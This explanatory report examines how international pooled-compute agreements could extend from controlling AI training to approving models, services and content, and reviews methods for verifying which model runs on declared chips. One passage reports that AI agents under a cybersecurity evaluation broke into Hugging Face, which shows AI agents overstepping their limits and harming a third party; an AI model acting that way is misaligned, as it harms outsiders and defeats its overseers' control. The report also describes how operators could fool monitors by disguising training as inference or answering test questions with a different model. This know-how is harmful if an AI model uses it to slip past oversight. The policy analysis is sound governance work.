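# Approving AI inference and deployment on pooled compute, and control over global AI services

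## What would be approved, and on whose chips?

Pooled compute means AI chips gathered into declared facilities under common monitoring, whether or not their ownership changes. Several researchers have proposed it as part of an international agreement on AI safety. Training the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, and inspectors who know where those chips are can check whether anyone is using them to train a forbidden model. But the same chips run the chatbots and coding assistants that people use every day. An international authority with the power to review work on these chips might review only training, or it might end up deciding which AI services the world may use.

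Suppose a company has built a new chatbot. It rents 2,000 chips in a monitored data centre, plans to serve customers in thirty countries, and asks the authority for permission. The authority's power depends on what its approval covers. Approval could mean that these chips may run a finished model, as long as they do not train a new one. It could instead mean that this particular model is safe enough to run, that this company may sell this product to these customers, or even that the chatbot may answer the questions people ask it.

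### Training a model and running it

An AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets or changes those weights. The chips calculate how far the model's output was from the desired output, adjust each weight slightly, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Inference is running the model to answer a question, which leaves the weights unchanged. Deployment is making a model available to users as a product or service, often through an API, an interface through which customers send requests to a model that runs on someone else's chips. A company that sells access through an API keeps the weights to itself, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone with enough chips can run the model without asking.

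Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which is why one chip can do either. They differ more in the traffic between chips. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging updates to the weights, while a group of chips doing inference needs to send little more than text outside the group. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest limiting the bandwidth out of a group of chips so that it can carry answers but not training updates. They list inference-only chips among the technologies that still need to be developed.

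A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the total FLOP it uses. An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a draft treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of any "covered chip cluster", a set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents. They calculate that 16 H100s, working at 8-bit precision and half their top speed, would need about two years to reach the prohibited size. On the same assumptions, the chatbot company's 2,000 chips, if they are H100s, would reach it in about six days. An authority enforcing the training limit would therefore have to monitor chips rented to run a chatbot, even if it had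 no interest in chatbots themselves.

### Whose chips

The mildest form of pooling leaves the chips where they are. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a large data centre stays in private hands, and its owner keeps selling computing time but accepts inspectors, cameras and meters. A nearly identical treaty text on the website If Anyone Builds It gives "running old models" as an example of work such a data centre could continue.

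Small clusters are harder to monitor because inspectors cannot be stationed at every site. The owners might have to ship their chips to a larger shared site and use them over the network. Scher and colleagues do not consider this overly onerous, because cloud customers already work that way. But a cloud customer can switch providers, while the owner of relocated chips would need the authority's consent to move them again, because the same draft requires approval for every transfer of AI chips.

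Governments could also own the facilities jointly. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a self-described work in progress, sketches an organisation of nine founding countries that would build AGI, which it defines as AI able to do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. Half of its data centres would be in the United States and the rest in the other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough for ordinary decisions. Deployment decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block a release on its own, but would need the support of at least five of its eight partners to approve one. The precedent is Intelsat, the international organisation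 that owned a global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that it is a better model than the more familiar CERN and Manhattan Project, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce.

In the Forethought scheme, the joint owners run the models themselves and decide who may use them as part of running the business, whereas under monitoring a company applies to a reviewer for approval. Non-member countries that agree to stop training frontier models, for instance, would receive cheap but restricted API access.

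Real cases of shared AI compute are more modest and have other purposes. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) amends the rules of the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, through which the European Union co-funds supercomputers. According to Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026), the change lets the Union invest in "AI gigafactories", very large AI data centres, and own a share of their computing time, which it then passes on to European startups. Where the Union buys access time in advance, a Council of the EU note limits the value of that time to 17% of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure. CDO Magazine's *EU Council Clears Path for AI Gigafactories to Boost Europe's Computing Power* (2026) reports that the sites are to support both training and deployment. The purpose is industrial, since Europe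 wants more computing capacity. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's short brief *Verification of Frontier AI* mentions a proposal closer to arms control, in which the parties to an agreement would build and guard neutral data centres together for especially sensitive computations.

Legal ownership of the chips may matter less than the power to switch them on. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing deployed AI agents, describes chips that run only with a signed digital licence. The licence states a computing budget and an expiry date, and the chip can check it offline. Whoever holds the signing key is the governing authority, and the paper treats custody of that key as a basic assumption about trust. A privately owned data centre could therefore stop working because a foreign official declined to renew its licence.

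### Four levels of approval

The chatbot company's request can receive an answer at four levels.

| Level | What the reviewer decides | A possible answer to the company | What the reviewer needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload approval | The kind of computation | "These chips may do inference but no training." | Number of chips, power use, traffic between chips, the operator's record of jobs |
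| Model approval | Which model may run | "They may run this version of this model." | Test results, and proof that the weights on the chips are the ones the testers examined |
| Service approval | Which product, from whom, for whom and where | "You may offer it to schools in these thirty countries." | The provider, its customers and their locations, the product's purpose and the tools attached to the model |
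| Content approval | What users may ask and what the model may answer | "It must refuse requests for help with nerve agents." | Prompts and answers, or reliable reports from a filter that reads them |

Workload approval requires the least information. A reviewer would need to know whether computing power is being used for training or inference, but not what a chatbot is for or which model it runs on. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the split of computing power between training and inference among the facts that outsiders could verify today or in the near future.

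Approving a model requires a judgement about risk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that developers must test future frontier models for how much they would increase access to weapons of mass destruction, and must deal with any unmanageable risk before deploying them on a large scale. To enforce this rule, a verifier has to establish which models, data and code were in use. A more demanding version would require international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a given system is safe. Scher and Thiergart think ideal coordination might work this way, but they settle for limits on the size of training runs because AI safety is not yet understood well enough to support approval based on safety cases.

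Approving a model does not settle what the finished product can do. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that a model of modest ability can become a powerful agent once a company gives it tools, lasting memory and a program that lets it act repeatedly. An authority worried about what AI does in the world would therefore have reason to examine the product and its customers, which is a much larger job. Identity checks suit a handful of firms that rent big clusters for months, as Ansari observes, but an API receives a great many small requests, many of them generated by other programs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists one check on deployment that verification might include, which is whether an AI system is in use in a particular industry, such as healthcare, finance or the military.

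Companies already practise a form of content approval on their own services. Scher and colleagues note that many of them watch for users who seek help with biological weapons, though outsiders don't know how thorough that monitoring is. The same practice would be different if an international body carried it out. Ansari points out that monitoring individual queries directly affects the privacy of the people who send them, in a way that monitoring a training run does not.

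One institution need not hold all four powers. A treaty could let an international authority approve workloads and leave models, services and content to companies and national law. The question is whether a regime can stop there. It arguably can, because an authority that aims to catch forbidden training only needs to tell training from other workloads, and can leave the rest alone.

The first objection is that developers can also make a model more capable at the inference stage, by letting it reason for longer or produce many answers and keep the best. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that a capability which takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that makes up the difference with repeated inference. An authority that approved the second model's workload as "inference" would learn very little about it from that label. Scher and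 colleagues accept a related point about their own draft, that controls on training come too late once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, and that controls on inference would be more invasive.

### Who decides today

Outside the thought experiment, the chatbot company has no such authority to apply to. It first decides for itself whether to release a model, at what price and on what terms. If it rents chips, the cloud host then decides whether to accept it as a customer. The firm that serves a model is often not the firm that trained it, so Ansari treats developer, deployer and user as separate parties, each of whom could break a rule without the others. Cloud companies are usefully placed because they both allocate chips for training and handle inference requests. Open-weight models are the exception, because once a developer has published the weights, neither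 it nor any host can prevent someone with suitable hardware from running them.

National and regional regulators set limits on these private choices. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and attaches extra duties to it. A United States executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Ansari compares these thresholds with the United Kingdom's non-statutory code and finds that none of them places obligations on inference. Beyond its compute threshold, the AI Act also governs how companies place AI systems on the market and how people use them, as the Council of the EU notes in the first recital of its 2026 regulation. European law therefore already regulates some aspects of AI services.

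The United States and China, the two countries that matter most to any agreement, have not settled who is responsible for evaluating AI risk. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a US executive order of June 2026 as the start of a classified process for evaluating cyber risks, which remains voluntary, contested and incomplete. In China, it identifies eight state bodies with a stake, including the internet regulator and the army, but finds no body with a clear mandate to evaluate frontier AI risk.

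No international authority has the power to approve AI workloads, models, services or content. Even some ambitious proposals for talks between Washington and Beijing would create something far weaker. The Center for American Progress proposes an emergency line for urgent safety concerns and a working group in which each government explains how it uses testing and restrictions to pace its own frontier development. Each government would still make those decisions itself.

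## Do proposals for pooled compute cover running models as well as training them?

The most detailed proposal for pooled compute is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. It is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The draft controls training tightly but mostly leaves the running of existing models alone, and no clause requires a licence to deploy a model. Several provisions could still let an authority shut down or reshape AI services. Scher and colleagues also base their case for leaving inference alone on how capable AI models were in August 2025.

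### What the draft agreement controls

Under Article IV, anyone may use up to 10²² FLOP for a training run without approval. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must first report its code and data to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's technical staff. The run can begin only after inspectors from the United States and China, both on site, have approved it in writing. Either side may refuse or demand changes. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are banned, but the technical body may grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Further training of a model that already existed when the agreement took effect is capped at 10²³ FLOP.

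The draft defines a training run as any computation that adjusts a model's weights, which includes small updates to a finished model but not writing better prompts. The chatbot company with 2,000 rented H100s could therefore answer its customers' questions all year without anyone approving its model. But on the drafters' assumptions about chip speed, those chips perform 10²² FLOP in about 84 minutes. Any longer update to the model would need signatures from both American and Chinese inspectors, and an update of more than about 14 hours would be illegal if the model predates the agreement.

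Article V gives each country 120 days to gather every covered chip cluster into declared facilities. The country must then update its register of these clusters at least every 90 days. The threshold for coverage is 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The rule applies whatever the chips are used for, so a company must declare its chips even if it only runs finished models. Smaller clusters may stay where they are, and nobody would routinely check which models they run.

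Under Article VII, inspectors check that declared chips are not doing anything prohibited, "such as large-scale AI training". Operators declare their workloads, and inspectors may test those declarations by using cameras, measuring power and network traffic, or rerunning some of the work. In their commentary, the drafters permit "running old models", and they want services such as the current versions of ChatGPT to continue. Their timetable lets data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents keep operating from the first day of monitoring, to avoid interrupting inference.

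The permission lasts only while verification works. If the technical body judges that its methods cannot verify some chips well enough, the owner must power them off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. A chatbot running on those chips would go down, even if nobody had found anything wrong with it.

An Executive Council stands above the technical body. It begins with two members, the United States and China, who must agree on every Council decision, and either can veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change the training thresholds, the size of a covered cluster or the limits on AI research, but the changes lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them. The veto presumably extends to power-off orders, which would allow either country to protect its own data centres, while countries outside the Council could not.

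### Where control over services could enter

The only deployment the draft bans outright is that of superintelligence. The technical body may request and test a copy of a model trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but the stated purpose of the tests is to decide whether the agreement's thresholds need changing. The draft gives the body no power to forbid the release of a finished model.

Some of the wording could support a wider reading. Scher and colleagues describe clarifying limits on AI "research, development, and deployment" as a job for the technical body, even though no article sets general limits on deployment. Their definition of "dangerous AI activities" also lets the technical body elaborate the list later. Article VII gives large-scale training only as an example of prohibited use, so the technical body could argue, without any amendment, that certain kinds of inference are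 prohibited too. But a dangerous activity must substantially increase the risk that someone creates superintelligence, so running a chatbot that criticises a government would not qualify.

Inspectors could also use their power to approve training to influence releases, because the draft does not limit their grounds for refusal. An inspector who disliked a company's plans for a medium-sized model could refuse to sign until the company agreed to change how or where it would be released. The exceptions for medical technology and self-driving cars already require a judgement about what a model is for, which is closer to approving a service than to counting FLOP.

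Technical restrictions could also change services. The technical body may cap the speed of chips or of their memory to make training harder to hide. A chatbot has to read its model's weights from memory again for each piece of text it produces, so a tight cap on memory speed would make it slower and more expensive to run.

The clearest control over deployment concerns countries outside the agreement. Members may not sell them AI chips without special authorisation. Non-members could still rent computing time or use models over the internet, but the drafters add that members could cut off this access too by banning them from "accessing AI models via APIs". The ban is optional and appears in the commentary, not in the articles. If members adopted it, they would decide which countries' residents may use which AI services.

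A country that leaves the agreement must give twelve months' notice and let its covered clusters be removed or disabled, so that it cannot later deploy dangerous systems, including any above the agreement's thresholds. Between 50 and 100 existing models were already above the 10²⁴ threshold in mid-2025. Members could keep running these models, but a country that left would have to lose the ability to run them.

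Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual path towards the full agreement. At an early stage, the United States and China would notify each other of major deployments above an agreed size, but neither would need the other's permission.

### What changed from the earlier draft

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Much of the text is the same, but the later version moves power from a broad international body to the two leading AI countries.

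| Subject | Website draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. Most decisions need a majority. | The United States and China at first. Decisions need both, and either can veto the technical body. |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Thirty days of silence from the agency counts as approval, though the agency can extend the period. | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing. |
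| Amendments | Any member country can block one. | The Executive Council can adopt one by itself. |
| Chips whose use nobody can verify | The owner must power them off. | The same, and verification may include a means for the Council to disable chips remotely. |
| Restricted research | Includes new methods of creating frontier models that would make AI more efficient to deploy or use. | Covers methods of training general-purpose AI, with more room for specific applications. |

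The website's *Article VII* already included the duty to power off unverifiable chips, with a note that inspectors should see only the information they need, and no military secrets or sensitive user data. The later draft adds the remote switch, which could make enforcement faster and less dependent on the owner's cooperation but would also stop every service on the disabled chips.

The new amendment rule matters more for the future of deployment. A single country could have blocked a clause requiring licences for AI services under the website draft, whereas under the November draft the United States and China could agree between themselves to add one, and it would bind every other member.

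By contrast, the drafters narrowed the text on research, removing efficiency in deployment from the grounds for restricting it. But their commentary still counts better inference algorithms among the advances an agreement would have to stop, so it is somewhat unclear how much difference the narrower wording would make in practice.

### Proposals that do include approval of models

Few detailed proposals would pool chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sorted the enforcement measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that only one, by Scher and colleagues, gathers chips into monitored facilities. Four of the eight require an authority to approve certain training runs in advance, and two include licences for developers or users. Four include kill switches, which would presumably stop inference as well as training. The classification has no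 category for approving a model's release. Such proposals may still exist, because Koopmanschap and Barten considered only works with substantial detail on enforcement and left out those that mainly discuss institutions.

One work outside their eight does propose that regulators approve releases. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes national regulation that grows stricter in four phases. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, and might eventually need regulators' approval for them. In the last phase, which Belfield calls release gate regulation, a regulator would review independent tests of a potentially high-risk model and decide whether the company may deploy it. If the tests did not show that the model was acceptably safe, the regulator could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

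These release gates would cover more models than the controls on training. In Belfield's scheme, a developer does not have to report a smaller training run in advance, but the resulting model still goes through testing before release. Oversight continues after release, in case people find uses or risks that the tests missed.

Under Belfield's proposal, each country would still decide whether a model could be released. The proposed International AI Agency is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities and promotes civilian nuclear power. The AI agency would write common standards, check that countries follow them and help spread the benefits of AI, but it would not approve individual products. A separate agreement would deny advanced chips to any country whose regulation the agency had not certified. If certification came to require checks that a model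 must pass before release, the agency would shape the rules for every release without deciding individual cases. A government that disagreed could keep its own rules, but it would lose its supply of advanced chips.

Scher and Thiergart go further in principle, suggesting that international approval of safety cases could restrict the deployment of dangerous AI as well as its development. They regard such approval as a possible ideal but not yet a practical goal. A company might then need an international body's consent to release a model, even if the release were legal in every country where it had customers. Enforcing this would require monitoring inference, which Scher and Thiergart consider critical to many possible goals of an agreement. Such monitoring is difficult because the monitors have to know about every running copy. One approach they suggest is to secure the weights so that they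 never leave a data centre and to monitor that data centre closely.

The proposals differ on who would approve models. Belfield would give the role to national regulators, and the ideal that Scher and Thiergart describe might give it to an international body. The November 2025 draft does not give it to anyone. Whether it could stay that way depends on how strong the pressures are to extend control from training to inference.

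### Pressures to extend control to inference

The need for verification creates the most immediate pressure to cover inference as well as training. An operator who wants to hide a training run will call it inference, so even an authority that puts no restrictions on inference must be able to check that claim. Scher and Thiergart describe one way to check, called compute accounting. The data centre records what its chips did, inspectors verify the record, and the operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for an illegal training run.

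Inspectors can leave very few chip-hours unexplained in a large data centre if they want to rule out a prohibited run. On the drafters' assumptions, 100,000 H100s can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, or about 0.4% of a month, so the inspectors would have to account for more than 99.6% of the facility's working time that month. The same run would take the chatbot company's 2,000 chips almost a fifth of the month, so the inspectors could leave much more of those chips' time unexplained.

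An authority for training would therefore have to check almost all the inference in the largest data centres, but only to establish that the work was inference. It would not need to judge the model, the customers or the conversations, unless the technical checks required that information to tell training from inference. Better checks might reduce the authority's power over services, because with poor checks it has to choose between trusting the operator and turning off the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort, and point out that good verification makes it unnecessary because permitted work can continue.

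Limits on training cannot reach models that already exist. The term "old models" has no fixed date and covers whatever exists when the agreement takes effect, so each year of delay adds more capable systems to those permitted. In August 2025, the permitted systems would have included nothing as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named it the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest on its own risk scale. According to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would receive its full cyber capabilities. If the November 2025 draft took effect now, Astra would be an old model, and the articles would not require its operator to keep restricting access to those capabilities.

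Running AI agents has already caused harm outside a laboratory. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated the incident in August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI had not offered these agents to the public, so a rule that applied only when a company released a model would have come too late, and a limit on training would not have covered them. Preventing this kind of harm requires rules about how a developer may run a model, including in its own tests.

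Such incidents are a good argument for safeguards on the most capable models, but a weaker one for putting the body that monitors chips in charge of them. OpenAI itself restricted Astra, and a national regulator could make such restrictions compulsory. International approval is more attractive if governments do not trust each other's regulators, or if a model could cause severe damage abroad before its home government acted. Even then it would have limits. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can feasibly stop people from using powerful models whose weights are already public, and instead try to prevent large modifications of those models.

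Approving a model once might not be enough, either, because it could become more dangerous after passing its tests, even if its weights don't change. Users sometimes discover prompts that make an old model perform much better at an important task, and Scher and colleagues want the technical body to watch for this.

Control over hosting could also help enforce the limits on training. Suppose a company trains a prohibited model in a secret data centre with 1,000 H100s, which would take less than twelve days on the drafters' assumptions. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect facilities with around 10,000 H100-equivalents or more but might miss smaller ones, so the company might not be caught. But to earn money from the model on a large scale, it would need many more chips, most of them in declared facilities. If those facilities refused to host the model, the company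 would have much less to gain from training it. Belfield uses a similar incentive for countries, which would join his system partly to get chips for training and large-scale inference.

The November 2025 draft makes little use of this incentive. A country that discovers an illegal training run must stop and report it, but Article IV does not settle what should happen to the weights if the run has already finished. The Council could impose extra restrictions on the country's AI activities as a penalty, possibly including a ban on running the model.

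A hosting rule would deter a company looking for customers more than a government looking for a military or research advantage, because the government could run the model on the same hidden chips that trained it. The rule could also come to affect more lawful developers over time. A short list of banned models would affect few of them, but the maker of a banned model could alter its weights slightly and present it as new. To prevent this, the authority might demand proof of how every hosted model was trained, and a chatbot company would then need approval even for a lawful model.

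AI research creates the most far-reaching pressure to cover inference as well as training. The draft agreement restricts research that would make general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train. People do much of this research, but a model can contribute through inference by writing code, proposing experiments and analysing results. An operator could therefore stay under every limit on training while using thousands of copies of a permitted model for forbidden research. To detect this, an inspector would have to know what the copies were working on, not only that the chips were running inference.

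Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of AI by a factor of three each year. After a year at that rate, 16 H100s could do in about eight months a training run that would now take them two years. If research went twice as fast and the gains compounded accordingly, the computation needed would fall ninefold over the year, and the run would take less than three months. A cluster too small to require monitoring could then produce a model that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

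### Does the judgement of August 2025 still hold?

Scher and colleagues knew about this problem when they chose not to regulate inference. They considered it much easier to check whether someone is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing dangerous research. They argued that the models of August 2025 did not "obviously seem capable enough" to advance superintelligence substantially through inference. They also warned that monitoring would become harder, and perhaps impossible, if capabilities kept improving before an agreement took effect.

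AI capabilities have kept improving. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published the same month, OpenAI announced that it had built what it calls an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both claims concern AI research, which the drafters thought models could not yet do well enough to matter.

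The figures need some care. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and people still supervised the work Claude led. OpenAI's system works under human direction, and people still set the company's research priorities. Both companies also have a commercial interest in appearing to lead, although such announcements also invite regulation. More importantly, the share of work a model leads doesn't measure the speed of research. Even if a model took on a quarter of the tasks, the whole project might still have to wait for the hardest ones.

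None of these figures shows a sustained doubling in the speed of AI research, and other evidence suggests that limits remain. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

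Overall AI progress has not obviously accelerated either. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rose at a similar rate, about 16 points a year. This evidence is indirect, since released models may lag behind research inside companies, and progress might have slowed without AI's help. But a large and lasting acceleration should eventually show up in the index.

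The evidence does not establish that inference now substantially advances the creation of superintelligence, but it undermines the drafters' reason for setting the problem aside. In August 2025, they could argue that models seemed too weak to raise it. By late 2026, two leading developers were reporting that their models did a meaningful part of AI research. An agreement that restricted this research when people did it but not when models did it would have an obvious gap.

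Closing the gap by monitoring what every model works on would require the intrusive controls that Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid. They could instead keep their lighter regime by allowing declared chips to run only models no more capable than those of August 2025. Inspectors would not have to read prompts to look for forbidden research, but someone would have to approve models by deciding which were weak enough, and check that no others were running. Many of the services that people now use could no longer run on declared chips.

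## How could an authority check which model is running, and what would it learn about users?

If an authority allowed declared chips to run only approved models, it would have to check that no other models were running. The simplest check is to send test questions as a customer would and compare the answers with the approved model's. This reveals nothing about other users. But Baker and colleagues point out that an operator might recognise the tests and answer them with a different model. Test questions also can't detect models the operator does not offer to the public, such as one it uses for its own research.

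The authority would therefore have to check the chips themselves. The table lists six ways to do this, roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Method | Level of approval it can support | What passes through the inspectors' equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring power and network traffic | Workload | How hard the chips work, and when |
| Limiting bandwidth between groups of chips | Workload | The volume of data entering and leaving each group |
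| Re-running a sample of the work | Model | Weights, code, and some prompts and answers |
| Certificates signed by the chips | Model | Fingerprints of the model, code and data |
| Chips that run only approved models | Model, and perhaps service | The same fingerprints, or nothing at all |
| Reading prompts and answers | Content | Users' conversations |

### Measuring power and network traffic

Inspectors can attach sensors to chips or server racks to record power use, temperature and the volume of network traffic. They then compare the readings with the operator's record of jobs. Baker and colleagues list three signs of hidden work: the declared jobs run more slowly than they should, the chips use more power than those jobs need, or the detailed pattern of the readings does not match those jobs.

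These signs are hard to interpret because power use does not translate simply into an amount of computation. An AI chip may run at anywhere from less than 1% to around 90% of its theoretical speed, depending on the job and the software. Precise results might require a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of sensors worldwide. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less accurate. Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors would struggle to classify jobs from these signs if a government were trying to disguise them. Temporary access to the operator's code would help, because inspectors could then record the signs that known jobs produce.

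The readings contain no prompts, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that they cannot show what the chips are computing. They could still expose business secrets. Power use rises and falls with demand, so a competitor who obtained the readings could estimate how quickly a service was growing. Suitable sensors may already exist, but Baker and colleagues list analysis of the readings as an unsolved problem.

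### Limiting bandwidth between groups of chips

A gradient, the update that groups of chips exchange during training, contains one number for every weight. At two bytes per number, the gradient for a model with a trillion weights is about 2 terabytes. In ordinary training, the groups exchange gradients at every step, and a large run takes many thousands of steps.

Answering questions requires far less traffic. Models produce text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and each token takes up about four bytes. A service that produces 50,000 tokens a second therefore sends out roughly 0.2 megabytes a second. If inspectors capped the traffic leaving each group at 2 megabytes a second, ten times what this service needs, sending one gradient would take a million seconds, or more than eleven days. Images and video take far more data than text, so services that produce them would need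 a higher cap.

The cap cannot apply between individual chips, because a large model does not fit on one. At one byte per weight, a trillion-weight model takes up a terabyte, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Each copy therefore needs at least 13 H100s, and these need fast links because they exchange intermediate results for every token. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and very slow links to everything else.

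A group of that size could still train a model by itself. Its 128 H100s would reach the banned size of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months, on the draft agreement's speed assumptions. The chatbot company's 2,000 chips would form about sixteen such groups. Without the cap, they could finish a forbidden run together in six days, so the cap would slow the run but not prevent it. Groups of 16 H100s would need about two years and would be just large enough to hold one copy of the model. Smaller groups make hidden training slower, but they also limit the size of the models a company can serve.

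Newer training methods narrow the gap by exchanging updates less often and compressing them. If they reduced traffic a thousandfold, sending the data for an average step under the cap would take about 17 minutes instead of eleven days, and 10,000 steps would take about four months. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues led by researchers at Oxford, cautiously assumes that training spread over many data centres will lose very little efficiency. Developers also use inference as part of training, when one model writes text that another learns from. A bandwidth cap does not affect that work, which is one reason Baker and colleagues consider the distinction between training and inference too coarse for most of the rules they study.

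A bandwidth cap only supports workload approval. Inspectors would learn how much data a service sends, but not which model produced it or what users asked. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough, provided inspectors had physical access to the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten found limits on bandwidth or delay in five of the eight proposals they compared. Inference-only chips are a less advanced option. *Summary*, an informal guide published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in March 2026, notes that the market for chips specialised in inference is growing, but warns that a determined government might still manage to train on them.

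### Re-running a sample of the work

Inspectors can check whether the declared model produced an answer by running it again. The operator records every job, including the model, the code, the prompts and the answers. It then gives the inspectors a cryptographic commitment, a short string calculated from those records. The string doesn't reveal the records, but it would no longer match if the operator changed them later. The inspectors choose some jobs at random, and a machine that both sides trust repeats them and compares the new answers with the recorded ones.

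The sample can be small. If an unapproved model wrote 1% of the recorded answers, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, whether the service answers a million questions or a billion. But the sample comes from the operator's records, so it would miss a model whose answers the operator didn't record. Inspectors would have to look for such a model by accounting for how all the chips spent their time.

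The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, because software often chooses words at random and chips can round numbers differently. Baker and colleagues identify six such causes and find a fairly simple remedy for each, such as recording the starting point of the random choices. Some models process many users' prompts together in a batch, and the other prompts can influence how the model handles each one. The remedy for this affects privacy, because inspectors might have to re-run the whole batch to repeat one user's answer, including the prompts of people who were not in the sample.

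The operator must also keep prompts that it might otherwise delete. Some AI companies promise certain customers not to retain any data, and a storage rule could conflict with those promises or with data protection law. Baker and colleagues suggest deleting the records after a few days, keeping them in the user's own country, or letting large customers store their own. Inspectors could also choose their sample from fingerprints of the prompts, and the operator could then delete the rest. Privacy is a greater obstacle than expense, since storage would add only about 0.01% to the cost of inference.

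Inspectors could check the model without reading the prompts by using what Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster, in which the authority supplies and secures the computers and the operator controls what information leaves them. The operator could release only whether the answers matched. It would still have to put its weights and code, which are among its most valuable secrets, on the authority's machines. Inspectors would also have to examine the code, because a dishonest operator might write a program that doesn't do what it appears to do.

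Harack and colleagues suggest placing the machines in a neutral country and perhaps letting each side keep the right to wipe the machines' memory in an emergency. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", and in 2026 MIRI still listed it as a research target.

### Certificates signed by the chips

A chip could also provide evidence of which model it is running. The authority tests a model and calculates a fingerprint of its weights, a short string that would almost certainly change if anyone altered even one of them. When an operator loads a model, the chip calculates its fingerprint and signs it with a secret key stored in the hardware. The resulting certificate can link an answer to the approved weights without showing inspectors the weights, the prompt or the answer. Each approval would cover only one exact version of the weights, because even a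 small safety fix changes the fingerprint and would need a new entry on the approved list.

Some of the technology exists. Confidential Computing, a security feature of recent AI chips such as the H100, lets two parties run an agreed program on their private data without either seeing the other's. The UK AI Security Institute has used versions of it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software. According to Baker and colleagues, developers have also released a limited version of the certificates.

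A certificate for one answer can show that a particular model answered a particular customer. That is enough if the rule is that companies must provide the model they advertise. But it doesn't show whether other models were running on the same chips, which an authority would also want to know. The authority could learn that only if every job left a certificate that the operator could not delete, and if it knew about all the chips.

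The certificates are also only as reliable as the chips' security. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related hardware security technologies. Manufacturers cannot repair some hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. In 2026, MIRI expected minimal versions of these checks to be available soon but doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced government.

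Harack and colleagues propose a second route that depends less on the AI chips. Separate devices in the network would create commitments for all the data passing between machines, and a neutral data centre would later check that data against the rules. Manufacturers could make simple versions of these devices with older processes, which both sides can inspect more easily. The cost and difficulty of installing them widely are unknown. Zero-knowledge proofs, which mathematically prove a fact without revealing the data behind it, might protect privacy even better, but Harack and colleagues find them impractical at scale because they require so much computation.

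### Chips that run only approved models

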